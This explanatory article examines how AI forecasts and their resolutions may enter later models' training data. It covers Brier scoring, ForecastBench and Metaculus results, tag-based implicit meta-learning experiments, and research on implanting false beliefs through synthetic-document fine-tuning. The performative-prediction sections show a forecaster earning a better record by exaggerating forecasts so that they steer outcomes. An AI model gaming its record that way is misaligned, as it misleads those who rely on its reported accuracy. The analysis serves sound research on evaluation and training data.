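# AI models trained on earlier models' forecasts and how those forecasts turned out

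## How AI forecasts and their outcomes become training text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now generate many published forecasts, and anyone can look up how the events turned out. Developers train later models on text that includes much of the public web. This text can therefore include an earlier model's forecast together with news of its outcome, and a later model may learn from the two to trust or distrust forecasts of that kind.

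Suppose that in January a model publishes a forecast giving an 80% chance that a mid-sized bank will agree to a takeover by June. Newspapers report the figure, traders repeat it, and some of them buy the bank's shares because of it. In May the bank's board accepts an offer. A year later, a developer gathers web text to train the next model. The text includes the 80% figure, the traders' commentary and the report of the deal, but probably nothing about whether the board would have accepted if the forecast had never been published. The forecasting model is the predecessor, and the model trained on the text is the successor.

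### Forecasts, resolutions and scores

A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. Its resolution is the recorded answer, yes or no, and a set of past forecasts together with their resolutions makes a forecast record. The usual grade for such a record is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Suppose the predecessor answered three questions:

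| Question | Forecast | Resolution | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the bank agree to a takeover by June? | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Will inflation pass 4% in May? | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Will the finance minister resign by August? | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The predecessor's average score is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.163. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The predecessor did better than that, though its forecast about the finance minister made its average much worse.

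The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, and it vanishes when f equals p. (This assumes that saying f leaves p alone, which the bank forecast may not have done.)

Calibration, a different property, means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Three questions are far too few to check it. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. In a public set of 1,417 questions from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, 27.3% resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 27.3% every time would be perfectly calibrated on that set and have a Brier score of about 0.20.

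### How a successor meets an old forecast

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and uses the most text. The developer has the model predict the next word throughout a huge corpus and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. Old forecasts in the corpus affect the weights too, usually without anyone having specifically chosen them.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training after pretraining, in which the developer trains the model on selected examples or rewards it for good answers. Forecast records suit fine-tuning unusually well because every resolved question has a known answer to grade forecasts against.

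Retrieval happens when the model is used. Software outside the model searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's input, next to the question. An old forecast retrieved this way can influence the answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

Retrieval is the route with direct evidence. In the spring 2026 tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the platform's own bots generally searched the internet, ran a prompt of about thirty lines five times and submitted an aggregate of the answers. Metaculus's 2024 rules let bots use any publicly available forecast, including those on Metaculus itself. For the 2026 comparison with human professionals, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts to keep the bots from copying them.

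### How accurate AI forecasts are in late 2026

This matters mainly if AI forecasts are both common and good. Two ongoing comparisons with skilled humans suggest that the best AI forecasts are now very good.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated test that draws 1,000 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflict and similar subjects. The test compares models with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In the first results, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was given the crowd's forecasts on the market questions and scored 0.122, about the same as the general public.

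The test now uses the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The three-question record above would score 59.6. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives Brier Index scores of 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems and 68.9 for superforecasters. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special tuning average a little over 61. The scores for the specialized systems and superforecasters correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.0973 and 0.0967.

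The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. It reports a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind are between 0.14 and 0.16. Because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, the institute says only that parity is likely.

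The larger problem is that the superforecasters and the models answered different questions. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and adjusts the scores statistically for question difficulty, a method it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells human superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* to measuring improving systems against a "frozen human baseline". Kučinskas and colleagues had earlier reported index scores of 70.6 for the superforecasters and 67.9 for the best models. The superforecasters' score then fell by 1.7 points although they had made no new forecasts, presumably because more questions resolved and the adjustment shifted. Index values from different dates are therefore poor guides to progress, and the shrinking gap between humans and models is only as reliable as the adjustment. The institute planned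 to collect new superforecasts in the autumn of 2026.

On market questions, entrants can see the current market price, which is already a forecast, so some of the apparent AI skill may come from the market. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

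Metaculus avoids the mismatch of questions. In its FutureEval series, bots and professional forecasters answer the same ones in the same season. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability), so zero means a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

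| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant lead for professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A gap of 0.26 points is tiny, equivalent to the professionals giving 60% to something that happened and the bots giving 59.8%. The p-value is 0.935, so the summer data give no grounds for calling either side better. They don't establish that the two are equal either. The spring season had 99 shared questions, and its 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

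The bot team, though, is made up of the ten best bots, which Metaculus picks by their results on separate questions. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. The web also contains forecasts from weaker bots. If a successor learns the headline claim that AI forecasters match the best humans and applies it to every AI forecast it reads, it will trust most of them too much.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. He adds that both human and AI superforecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, within the year.

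### Which records are public

Much of this material is public, and some of it is ready to use for training. ForecastBench releases its questions, the models' and humans' forecasts with their written reasoning, and the resolutions on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The license lets anyone reuse the data with attribution. In the 2025 design, a model supplied about 11,250 probabilities per question set, because many questions asked for forecasts at eight horizons, from a week to ten years. Seventeen models answering once each would produce about 190,000 probabilities every two weeks.

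The FutureSearch file is smaller but more detailed. Each row contains a question written before its outcome was known, the AI agent's probability, its reasoning for and against, what happened, and an explanation of why the question resolved that way. This format is very well suited to teaching a model how AI forecasts turn out.

Metaculus requires every bot in its 2026 tournament to post a comment explaining each forecast, and the 2024 rules promised to make all comments public once a question closed. The platform also has a page that compares bots' and professionals' forecasts with the outcomes. One question on that page was about how bots would place in a Metaculus forecasting cup. The professionals gave the result that occurred a probability of 0.7% and the bots gave it 81%, for squared errors of 0.986 and 0.036. Metaculus explains that the bots had failed to find the current rankings,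 which stood at 277th and 299th, and were optimistic about AI progress, while the professionals had found the rankings and relied on them too heavily. Anyone who read only the numbers would credit the bots with insight, and a later model trained only on those numbers would have no way to correct that impression.

Companies' forecasts appear in more scattered places. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) collects probabilities and reasoning from three commercial systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and keeps resolved and annulled questions on view so that the record stays complete. Other forecasts appear in essays. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used five minutes and $8 in credits and estimated a 7% chance. Preseen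 published its system's estimate, 8.8%, on its own public page. Both estimates are now in a widely read newsletter, fourteen years before anyone can score them. A record assembled from such sources is likely to have more gaps than a benchmark's, since nobody has to go back and record the outcomes.

### Whether the records reach training corpora

Nobody has shown publicly that any of these records is in a particular model's training data. Some plausibly are, because the records are public and easy to copy, but that is the only evidence that they have been used in pretraining.

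Karger and colleagues built the benchmark ForecastBench around future events because they assume that text from after a question's resolution date will include the outcome, so a fixed set of questions becomes obsolete once models train on that text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, likewise says that the test can't be contaminated because the outcomes are unknown. This protects the test only for models that take it before the questions resolve. After that, nothing in the design keeps the questions, forecasts and answers out of the next model's training data.

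Publishers' own restrictions may not keep a text out of training data either. The Metaculus page for *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which reports the spring results, has a tag asking search engines not to index it. The full text is also on GreaterWrong, a public mirror of the discussion site LessWrong, so a developer's crawler could miss the original and still collect the copy.

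Slightly more is known about fine-tuning. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues released *Raw Dataset from "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models"*, which contains questions they had used in their research on AI forecasting, taken from five forecasting platforms. Torchcast, a company whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary table in July 2026, told the Forecasting Research Institute that its system includes models it trained itself. In its account, the institute doesn't say what Torchcast trained them on.

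Outsiders could roughly test whether a new model was trained on the FutureSearch file. They could turn off the model's search access, show it questions from the file and ask what probability the original agent gave. If the model recalled those probabilities better than ones from a comparable file released after its training ended, it had probably been trained on the FutureSearch file. Testing whether it treats the file's contents as true would require a different experiment.

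### The links of the chain

The bank forecast can affect the successor's own forecasts in five steps. First, the predecessor publishes its 80% forecast. Traders and directors then act on it, which may change the outcome. Someone records the outcome where the forecast can still be found. The successor learns from the two together, and then reuses what it learned, either by repeating an old number or by trusting AI forecasts more in general.

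The files above show forecasts being published and recorded. Forecasts can also have influence through trading, which AI forecasters already do. One startup founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Trades on that scale can move a price that other forecasters read, though nothing in his account suggests that they changed any event. Tournament rules openly allow reuse through retrieval. Learning is the link with the least evidence. It would require a forecast record to change a successor's weights and, through them, how much it relies on AI forecasts. No study found so far tests all five links together.

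## How a model learns which sources to believe

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word, but that is enough to teach it to give some sources more weight than others. Suppose a corpus contains many articles in which an AI forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, and each article ends with "it happened" or "it didn't happen". The standard training penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the words that came next. If the events happen 80% of the time, a model that copies the forecaster's figure has an average penalty of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. A model that ignores the figure and gives each ending 50% has an average penalty of about 0.69. But if the events happen only half the time, copying the figure raises the average penalty to about 0.92, so training pushes the model away from it.

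Forecasts and outcomes are often in different documents, though. When the successor trains on a news report of the bank's takeover, the January forecast isn't in its input, so the forecast can help only if earlier training stored its content in the weights. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov uses two imaginary documents to illustrate the problem. A Wikipedia page states that "bgn" means Charles Darwin, and a post on the anonymous forum 4chan states that "qwe" means Marie Curie. If Wikipedia has generally helped the model predict other text and 4chan hasn't, training might store the link to Darwin more firmly. Experiments with artificial sources found this effect, which is called implicit meta-learning. The model learns how much to learn from a kind of text, although this isn't part of its training objective.

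### The experiment with random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the main experiment in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (2023), which they published in 2024 under a new title. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people. Six questions about each person covered gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers replaced each name with a random five-character alias so the model couldn't simply recall the answers.

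Separate statements each contained a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is Cleopatra. The tags were random six-character strings, so the model had to learn from the other training examples whether statements with a given tag were reliable.

In the first stage, the model trained on both statements and questions, as separate examples. For about 1,000 people, the statements carried one tag, here called the reliable tag, and always agreed with the answers to the questions. For another 1,000 or so, the statements carried the unreliable tag and always named the wrong person. The second stage used only statements, all about new people, and these were correct under both tags.

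| Stage | Tag | Statements agree with the answers? | Questions in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Reliable | Always | Yes |
| One | Unreliable | Never | Yes |
| Two | Reliable | Always | No |
| Two | Unreliable | Always | No |

The researchers then asked the model about the people from stage two. It answered more questions correctly about those introduced under the reliable tag than about the others. Nothing in stage two favored either tag, so the difference must have come from stage one. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and groupings.

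They describe the effect as small but statistically significant. It was clearer when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. Their ordinary questions are a less sensitive test, because a model can often guess someone's gender or occupation without knowing who the person is.

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers also weakened the link between a statement's tag and its truth. Let α be the share of reliable-tag statements in stage one that were correct, and also the share of unreliable-tag statements that were incorrect. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information and made no difference to what the model absorbed. They made more difference as α rose. At α = 0.95, the model absorbed false statements under the reliable tag more than true statements under the unreliable one, even though its training data included answers that contradicted the false statements.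 This suggests that a model can also absorb the occasional wrong forecasts of a source with a very good record.

The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with about 1 billion weights. Larger models from other families, GPT-Neo and Llama 2 7B, also showed it. Results were unclear for T5-3B, which has a different architecture. A tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version of the effect, so a billion weights isn't a strict minimum. Current models are far larger than any of these, but that alone doesn't show how strong the effect would be in them.

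The researchers also added a third tag that the model had never seen before stage two. The model apparently absorbed statements under this tag even better than those under the reliable tag, which remains unexplained. This didn't happen when the researchers merged the two stages into one. Possibly, stage one mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, and the model absorbed whatever else it read by default. If so, a successor might absorb AI forecasts even without a record of good ones, as long as it hasn't seen a record of bad ones.

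### What may cause the effect

The researchers' best-supported explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly alter the penalty on an example, and training moves the weights a small step against it. Write g_S for the gradient on a statement, g_Q for the gradient on a question about the same person, and η for the step size. After one training step on the statement, the penalty on the question changes by approximately

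−η (g_S · g_Q).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the statement also improves the model's answer to the question. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to reproduce the statement perfectly without getting better at answering the question.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that after stage one, before the model had trained on any stage-two statements, gradients for reliable-tag statements were already better aligned with those for the matching questions. The squared distance between gradients showed no such advantage and possibly the reverse, perhaps because the reliable-tag gradients were larger. The effect weakened as the researchers averaged gradients over more examples per step, which fits the explanation, but the model's general performance also declined. It is still unclear what produces the alignment.

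The researchers also tested whether the model looks up a statement's tag when it answers. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to identify which tag had introduced an alias, but the classifier failed in the standard setup. The tag therefore probably had its effect during training, by affecting how the weights changed. If the same is true of forecasts, a successor could learn the 80% figure because it came from a trusted source and later have no usable trace of that source.

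### From tags to forecasts

Resolved forecasts correspond to stage one. The tag is whatever marks a text as an AI forecast, the statement is the forecast, and news of the outcome serves as the answers. Unresolved forecasts, such as the estimates of a 7% and an 8.8% chance that respiratory infections will halve by 2040, correspond to stage two. If AI forecasts on resolved questions have generally agreed with the news, the successor should absorb these estimates more readily than similar numbers from a source with a worse record.

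The word order of forecasts is also favorable, because they usually name the event before the probability, and later questions also start from the event. In the experiment, the effect largely disappeared when the name came before the alias. This matches what other researchers found at about the same time, that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

The mapping is also weaker because each statement in the experiment was either right or wrong, while an 80% forecast doesn't contradict either outcome. Counting a forecast as right when it falls on the correct side of 50% doesn't solve this. In FutureSearch's question set, a forecaster who always said 27.3% would be "right" 72.7% of the time without knowing anything about individual questions. It's also unclear what it would mean for a successor to absorb a probability. The successor could repeat the 80% figure when asked about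 the takeover, or it could answer that the takeover will happen, which would be a different and worse error.

A second difficulty is identifying who made a forecast. Every statement in the experiment began with its tag, but a trader who repeats the 80% figure may not mention that it came from a model. The label "AI forecast" also covers both the best systems and the many that did worse than market prices, which lowers the equivalent of α for the label as a whole. A successor might learn more from a narrower label, such as a company's name.

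The layout of some forecast records may also limit what a model learns from them. FutureSearch's file puts each forecast and its outcome in the same row. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a similar layout by placing each statement directly before its question. The model learned to use reliable-tag statements in its input and ignore unreliable-tag ones, but it showed no implicit meta-learning because it never had to store the statements in its weights. Such files may therefore teach a successor to rely on forecasts it retrieves but do little to make it absorb forecasts during training. News reports scattered across the web are closer to the original experiment, but messier. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets and left realistic training data to future work.

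### Later evidence from training

Since 2025, several studies have tested labels, mostly web addresses and warnings, in more realistic training. Web addresses help models learn. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's address in front of it. Scrambled addresses also worked, which indicates that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that labels like these, including addresses, can harm performance on some tasks, because the model gets worse at inferring hidden features of a text from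 limited context.

These studies show that a source's identity is useful for prediction, which implicit meta-learning requires, but not that models absorb claims from better sources more firmly. If anything, the failure of quality scores is weak evidence against this, since a quality score is the closest thing to an explicit reliability label.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a claim's apparent source affects how far a model believes it. The study used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and another model trains on them. Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B, trained on 40,000 such documents per claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The researchers also rewrote the documents to credit the claims to well-known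 people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. These changes made no difference to how far the model accepted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in egregious claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Before training on the documents, the Llama model also rated many of them as highly synthetic when asked, but the training still changed its answers.

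Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same problem in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B. They trained it on documents that told invented stories, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 meters, while repeatedly warning that the stories were false. The average belief rate rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Yet models recognized the claims as false when the same documents were in their input.

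Both results give some reason to doubt that successors will carefully sort sources during training, but neither refutes the tag experiment. Slocum and colleagues changed how credible the sources looked without first giving those sources a record of being right or wrong. Their documents also all supported one claim, and around 10,000 documents were already enough for models to adopt the more plausible claims. They used 40,000, so they could easily have missed a small effect of source.

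There is some informal evidence that familiar cues reduce a model's belief in false documents more than bare warnings do. After *Negation Neglect* appeared, gabeorosan, a LessWrong user, ran fine-tuning experiments with different introductions to false documents. A flat denial had little effect, but attributing the text to a known fiction author or adding a denial from a credible expert significantly reduced belief. A model could have learned what these cues mean from ordinary text, so implicit meta-learning would predict their effect. However, these results come from a forum post about a few experiments and need a proper replication.

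If models absorb most claims by default, the source label may matter less than the number of documents that repeat a forecast. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in a claim typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Few individual forecasts get that much coverage, but a general claim such as "AI forecasters match the best humans" could get it much more easily.

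### Later evidence from prompts

Models distinguish between sources when the text is in their input, as it is after retrieval. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, and measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they attributed the facts to invented sources. Every model preferred a fact with a named source to one without. When both facts had sources, the models overall preferred governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Repeating the fact from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

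AI forecasters weren't among the sources in that study, so their place in the ranking is unknown. They may benefit from looking methodical, however. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. They calculated the weight a model gave to one source as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others),

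so 0 means that the model ignored the source and 1 means that it adopted the source's figure. In one example, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst claimed 49% with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. An interval that narrow is impossible for the study the analyst described. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that something seemed off, then settled on 52–55%. That gives the analyst a weight of between 0.82 and 0.91.

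Across the models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. The models could often find the flaw when they reviewed the claim on its own. Telling them exactly which checks to run didn't solve the problem, because the models that then trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Pradhan and Goley didn't test forecasts, but published AI forecasts often have the same features: a described method, arguments for and against, and a precise number such as 8.8%.

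Labels that identify text as AI-written often make models judge it less favorably. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested AI judges of literary style. They chose AI-written passages 64.1% of the time when the labels wrongly credited the passages to humans, 34.3 percentage points more than when the labels were accurate. For human judges the difference was 13.7 points. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 assessments of statements on social, political and health topics from four models. The models largely agreed when they didn't know the source, but much less when the researchers attributed a statement to an AI model or to a person of a stated nationality.

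The effect of a label also depends on what it is attached to. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) splits each AI judge's label bias into a part that persists across documents and a part specific to one document. The persistent share ranged from 19% for Claude Sonnet to 62% for another judge, Argon. A general dislike of AI-written prose is therefore weak evidence of how a successor model will treat AI forecasts, where AI has a much better record.

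*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the recent work most similar to the tag experiment, describes training a model on documents that follow from facts inside a special tag. Afterwards, the model tended to accept new facts when they appeared in the same tag in its prompt, and more so when training had covered more facts. The belief was weaker than after fine-tuning on documents about a specific claim, and the model abandoned it when someone pushed back over several turns. So a model can learn to trust new content because of the tag around it. This finding applies to forecasts that a successor model retrieves, but it doesn't show whether a source's good record makes the successor store new forecasts more firmly.

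The later work supports part of the older result. Models use source identity in training and weigh sources in their input, but the studies of false documents found that models in training made little distinction between documents that seemed credible and those that didn't. No study found so far repeats the two-stage test with real sources on a model of current scale, or with forecast records.

### When trust is correct

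If AI forecasts are accurate, it is reasonable for a successor model to learn to trust them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue more generally that teaching models which sources are reliable could help against misinformation. They also warn that a false but common view can appear to have consistent support and so teach a model to trust the wrong sources.

How much trust is right depends on the errors. Suppose the AI forecast misses an event's true chance by an error with variance A, and the successor's own estimate misses by an error with variance M. Assume also that the errors average zero and are unrelated, which is generous for two models that trained on much of the same text. If the successor gives weight w to the forecast and 1 − w to its own estimate, the variance of the combined error is

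w²A + (1 − w)²M,

which is smallest when w = M / (A + M). With typical errors of 10 percentage points for the forecast and 20 for the successor, A is 0.01 and M is 0.04, so the best weight is 0.8. The combined error then adds 0.008 to the expected Brier score, against 0.04 if the successor ignores the forecast. Refusing to trust AI forecasts on principle would be a costly mistake here.

The 0.8 weight comes from past questions, and future questions may be different. A forecast record covers only questions that have already resolved, so it overrepresents short-term ones. More of the unresolved forecasts in the same corpus will run for years. Suppose the typical AI error on those long-term forecasts is 30 points and the successor's own error is still 20. The best weight then falls to about 0.31. A successor that keeps using 0.8 adds about 0.059 to its expected Brier score, which is worse than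 if it had ignored the AI forecasts entirely.

A careful successor could keep separate records for short and long horizons, or for economic and political questions, and trust each kind of forecast according to its record. That would account for differences between questions, but it wouldn't reveal whether a good record was partly the result of forecasts influencing events. In the tag experiment, the answers were fixed in advance, so the statements couldn't affect them, but the bank's directors could read the 80% forecast before they voted.

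## How a forecast that changes its outcome earns a good record

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. People who read an authoritative forecast act on it, and their actions change the economy it describes. The forecast about the bank has the same problem, but forecasts of natural events such as eclipses don't, because publishing them doesn't change the event. Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces current research on them back to Morgenstern. Outcome influence is the effect that publishing a forecast has on whether the event happens.

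In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, showed that a public forecast can change the outcome and still be right. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters switch sides after reading it. If the published share is 0%, the actual share can't be lower, and if the published share is 100%, the actual share can't be higher. If the actual share changes without jumps as the published share goes from 0 to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. A forecast of that share will be correct even after voters react to it.

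The proof shows only that such a forecast exists. The curve may meet the diagonal several times, and then any of several forecasts would come true if the pollster published it.

### Forecasts that pull events toward them

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives two simple models of outcome influence. In the first, called drift, the event's probability moves toward the forecast and becomes

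αp̂ + (1 − α)p,

where p̂ is the published forecast, p is the probability the event would have had without it, and α is the strength of the influence. At α = 0 the forecast changes nothing, and at α = 1 the event simply takes on whatever probability the forecaster publishes.

In a hypothetical example, 100 banks each have an even chance of a takeover if nobody publishes a forecast. A predecessor that can't tell these banks from any others publishes a forecast of 90% for each. Traders and directors take the forecasts very seriously, so α is 0.8. The chance of each takeover becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. The expected Brier score is 0.82 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.81, or about 0.154.

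Now suppose the predecessor had sealed its forecasts, recording them before the event but showing them to nobody who could act on them. Each takeover would still have an even chance, and the same 90% forecasts would score 0.41.

| Forecast for every bank | Takeovers expected out of 100 | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, sealed or published | 50 | 0.25 |
| 90%, sealed | 50 | 0.41 |
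| 90%, published | 82 | 0.154 |
| 100%, published | 90 | 0.10 |

The last row is the most worrying because this predecessor reached a score similar to that of superforecasters without knowing anything about the banks. Its Brier score of 0.10 converts to 68.4 on the Brier Index, just under the 68.9 that Harford reported for superforecasters. The comparison is loose because those superforecasters answered different questions.

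Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to score well. Learning means predicting the world as it is, and steering means changing the world so that the predictions do better. For the 90% forecasts, learning alone gives the sealed score of 0.41, which is terrible, and steering lowers it by 0.256. The forecast record contains only the resulting score of 0.154.

With p = 0.5, the expected Brier score in the drift model works out to

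0.25 + (1 − 2α)(p̂ − 0.5)².

The second term shows how moving the forecast away from 50% affects the expected score. When α is below 0.5, every step away from 50% makes the expected score worse. When α is exactly 0.5, a forecast of 90% has the same expected score as one of 50%. When α is above 0.5, moving away from 50% improves the expected score, and the best-scoring forecasts are 0% and 100%.

For events that aren't coin tosses, less influence is enough for a certain forecast to beat an honest one. Suppose p is 0.7 and α is 0.4. Publishing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Publishing 100% raises the event's chance to 82% and gives a better score of 0.18. Chan proves a more general result for strictly proper scoring rules, which, like the Brier score, reward honesty when forecasts have no influence. If forecasts do have influence under the drift model, then for any p other than 0, 0.5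 and 1, the forecaster can always score better by exaggerating a little than by publishing p.

The size of the improvement depends on α, and weak influence alone barely distorts a record. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the best forecast is about 63.3%, which improves the expected score only from 0.24 to 0.2393.

Chan also considers audits, in which a forecaster is penalized if someone discovers that its forecast wasn't its real estimate. A heavy penalty brings the best forecast close to p but never equal to it, because the smallest exaggerations carry almost no expected penalty. Combining a fixed fee with audits would work in the model. But Chan says it isn't clear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and an auditor would need some idea of p, which nobody observes once the forecast is out.

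The score depends on whether the forecast has readers, but not on the forecaster's motives. A predecessor that publishes 90% because of a bug gets the same 0.154 as one that does so to improve its record. If two systems make identical 90% forecasts and only one has an audience, that one scores 0.154 and the other 0.41, and anyone who ranks them by record will conclude that the first is much more skilled.

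### Forecasts that undo themselves

Influence can also hurt a record. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Chan's second model, reversion, covers cases where a confident forecast makes the event less predictable, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win don't bother to vote. The event's probability becomes

0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)p, where ψ = 4(p̂ − 0.5)².

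The quantity ψ is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%, so a more extreme forecast moves the event's probability closer to 50%. The example of the 100 banks doesn't show this effect because their takeovers already had a 50% chance. But suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster who knows this and publishes 90% lowers the chance to 64.4%. The forecast's expected Brier score is then about 0.295, which is worse than the score from always saying 50%. If the forecast had been kept sealed, its expected score would have been 0.09.

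The forecast with the best expected score here, 0.156, is about 70%, and it leaves the candidate with a chance of nearly 84%. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that there must be a forecast that comes exactly true. Here it is 77.7%, and although it is perfectly calibrated, its expected score is worse, at 0.173.

A successor trained on records like this one would give too little weight to a good forecaster. Whether a forecast's influence makes the forecaster's record look better or worse therefore depends on what readers do with the forecast, which the record usually doesn't show.

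### Why calibration can't settle the matter

In the drift example, a careful reader might notice that events given a 90% chance happened only 82% of the time. This gap would look like slight overconfidence, even though the forecasts were 40 points away from the chances the takeovers would have had without the forecasts. A better forecaster could close the gap, leaving no sign of the problem in its record.

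Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, no matter how they affect outcomes. This holds even if the curve of outcomes against forecasts has jumps, which the 1954 proofs didn't allow. Calibration here is also stricter than usual, because the forecasts must pass a list of tests, each of which gives some questions and forecasts more weight than others. One test might give more weight to forecasts above 70% that a bank will be taken over. The forecasts pass a test if their weighted errors average out to about zero.

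One such algorithm chooses each new forecast by testing candidate numbers against its past errors. For each candidate, it adds up the errors of its past forecasts, giving the most weight to the most similar ones. If forecasts near 70% have been too low and forecasts near 80% too high, it searches between them for a number at which the errors cancel. This method doesn't depend on the cause of the errors, so it works equally well when the forecasts themselves caused them. After enough rounds, the final forecaster picks a past round at random and uses the rule from that round. Its remaining calibration error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves it.

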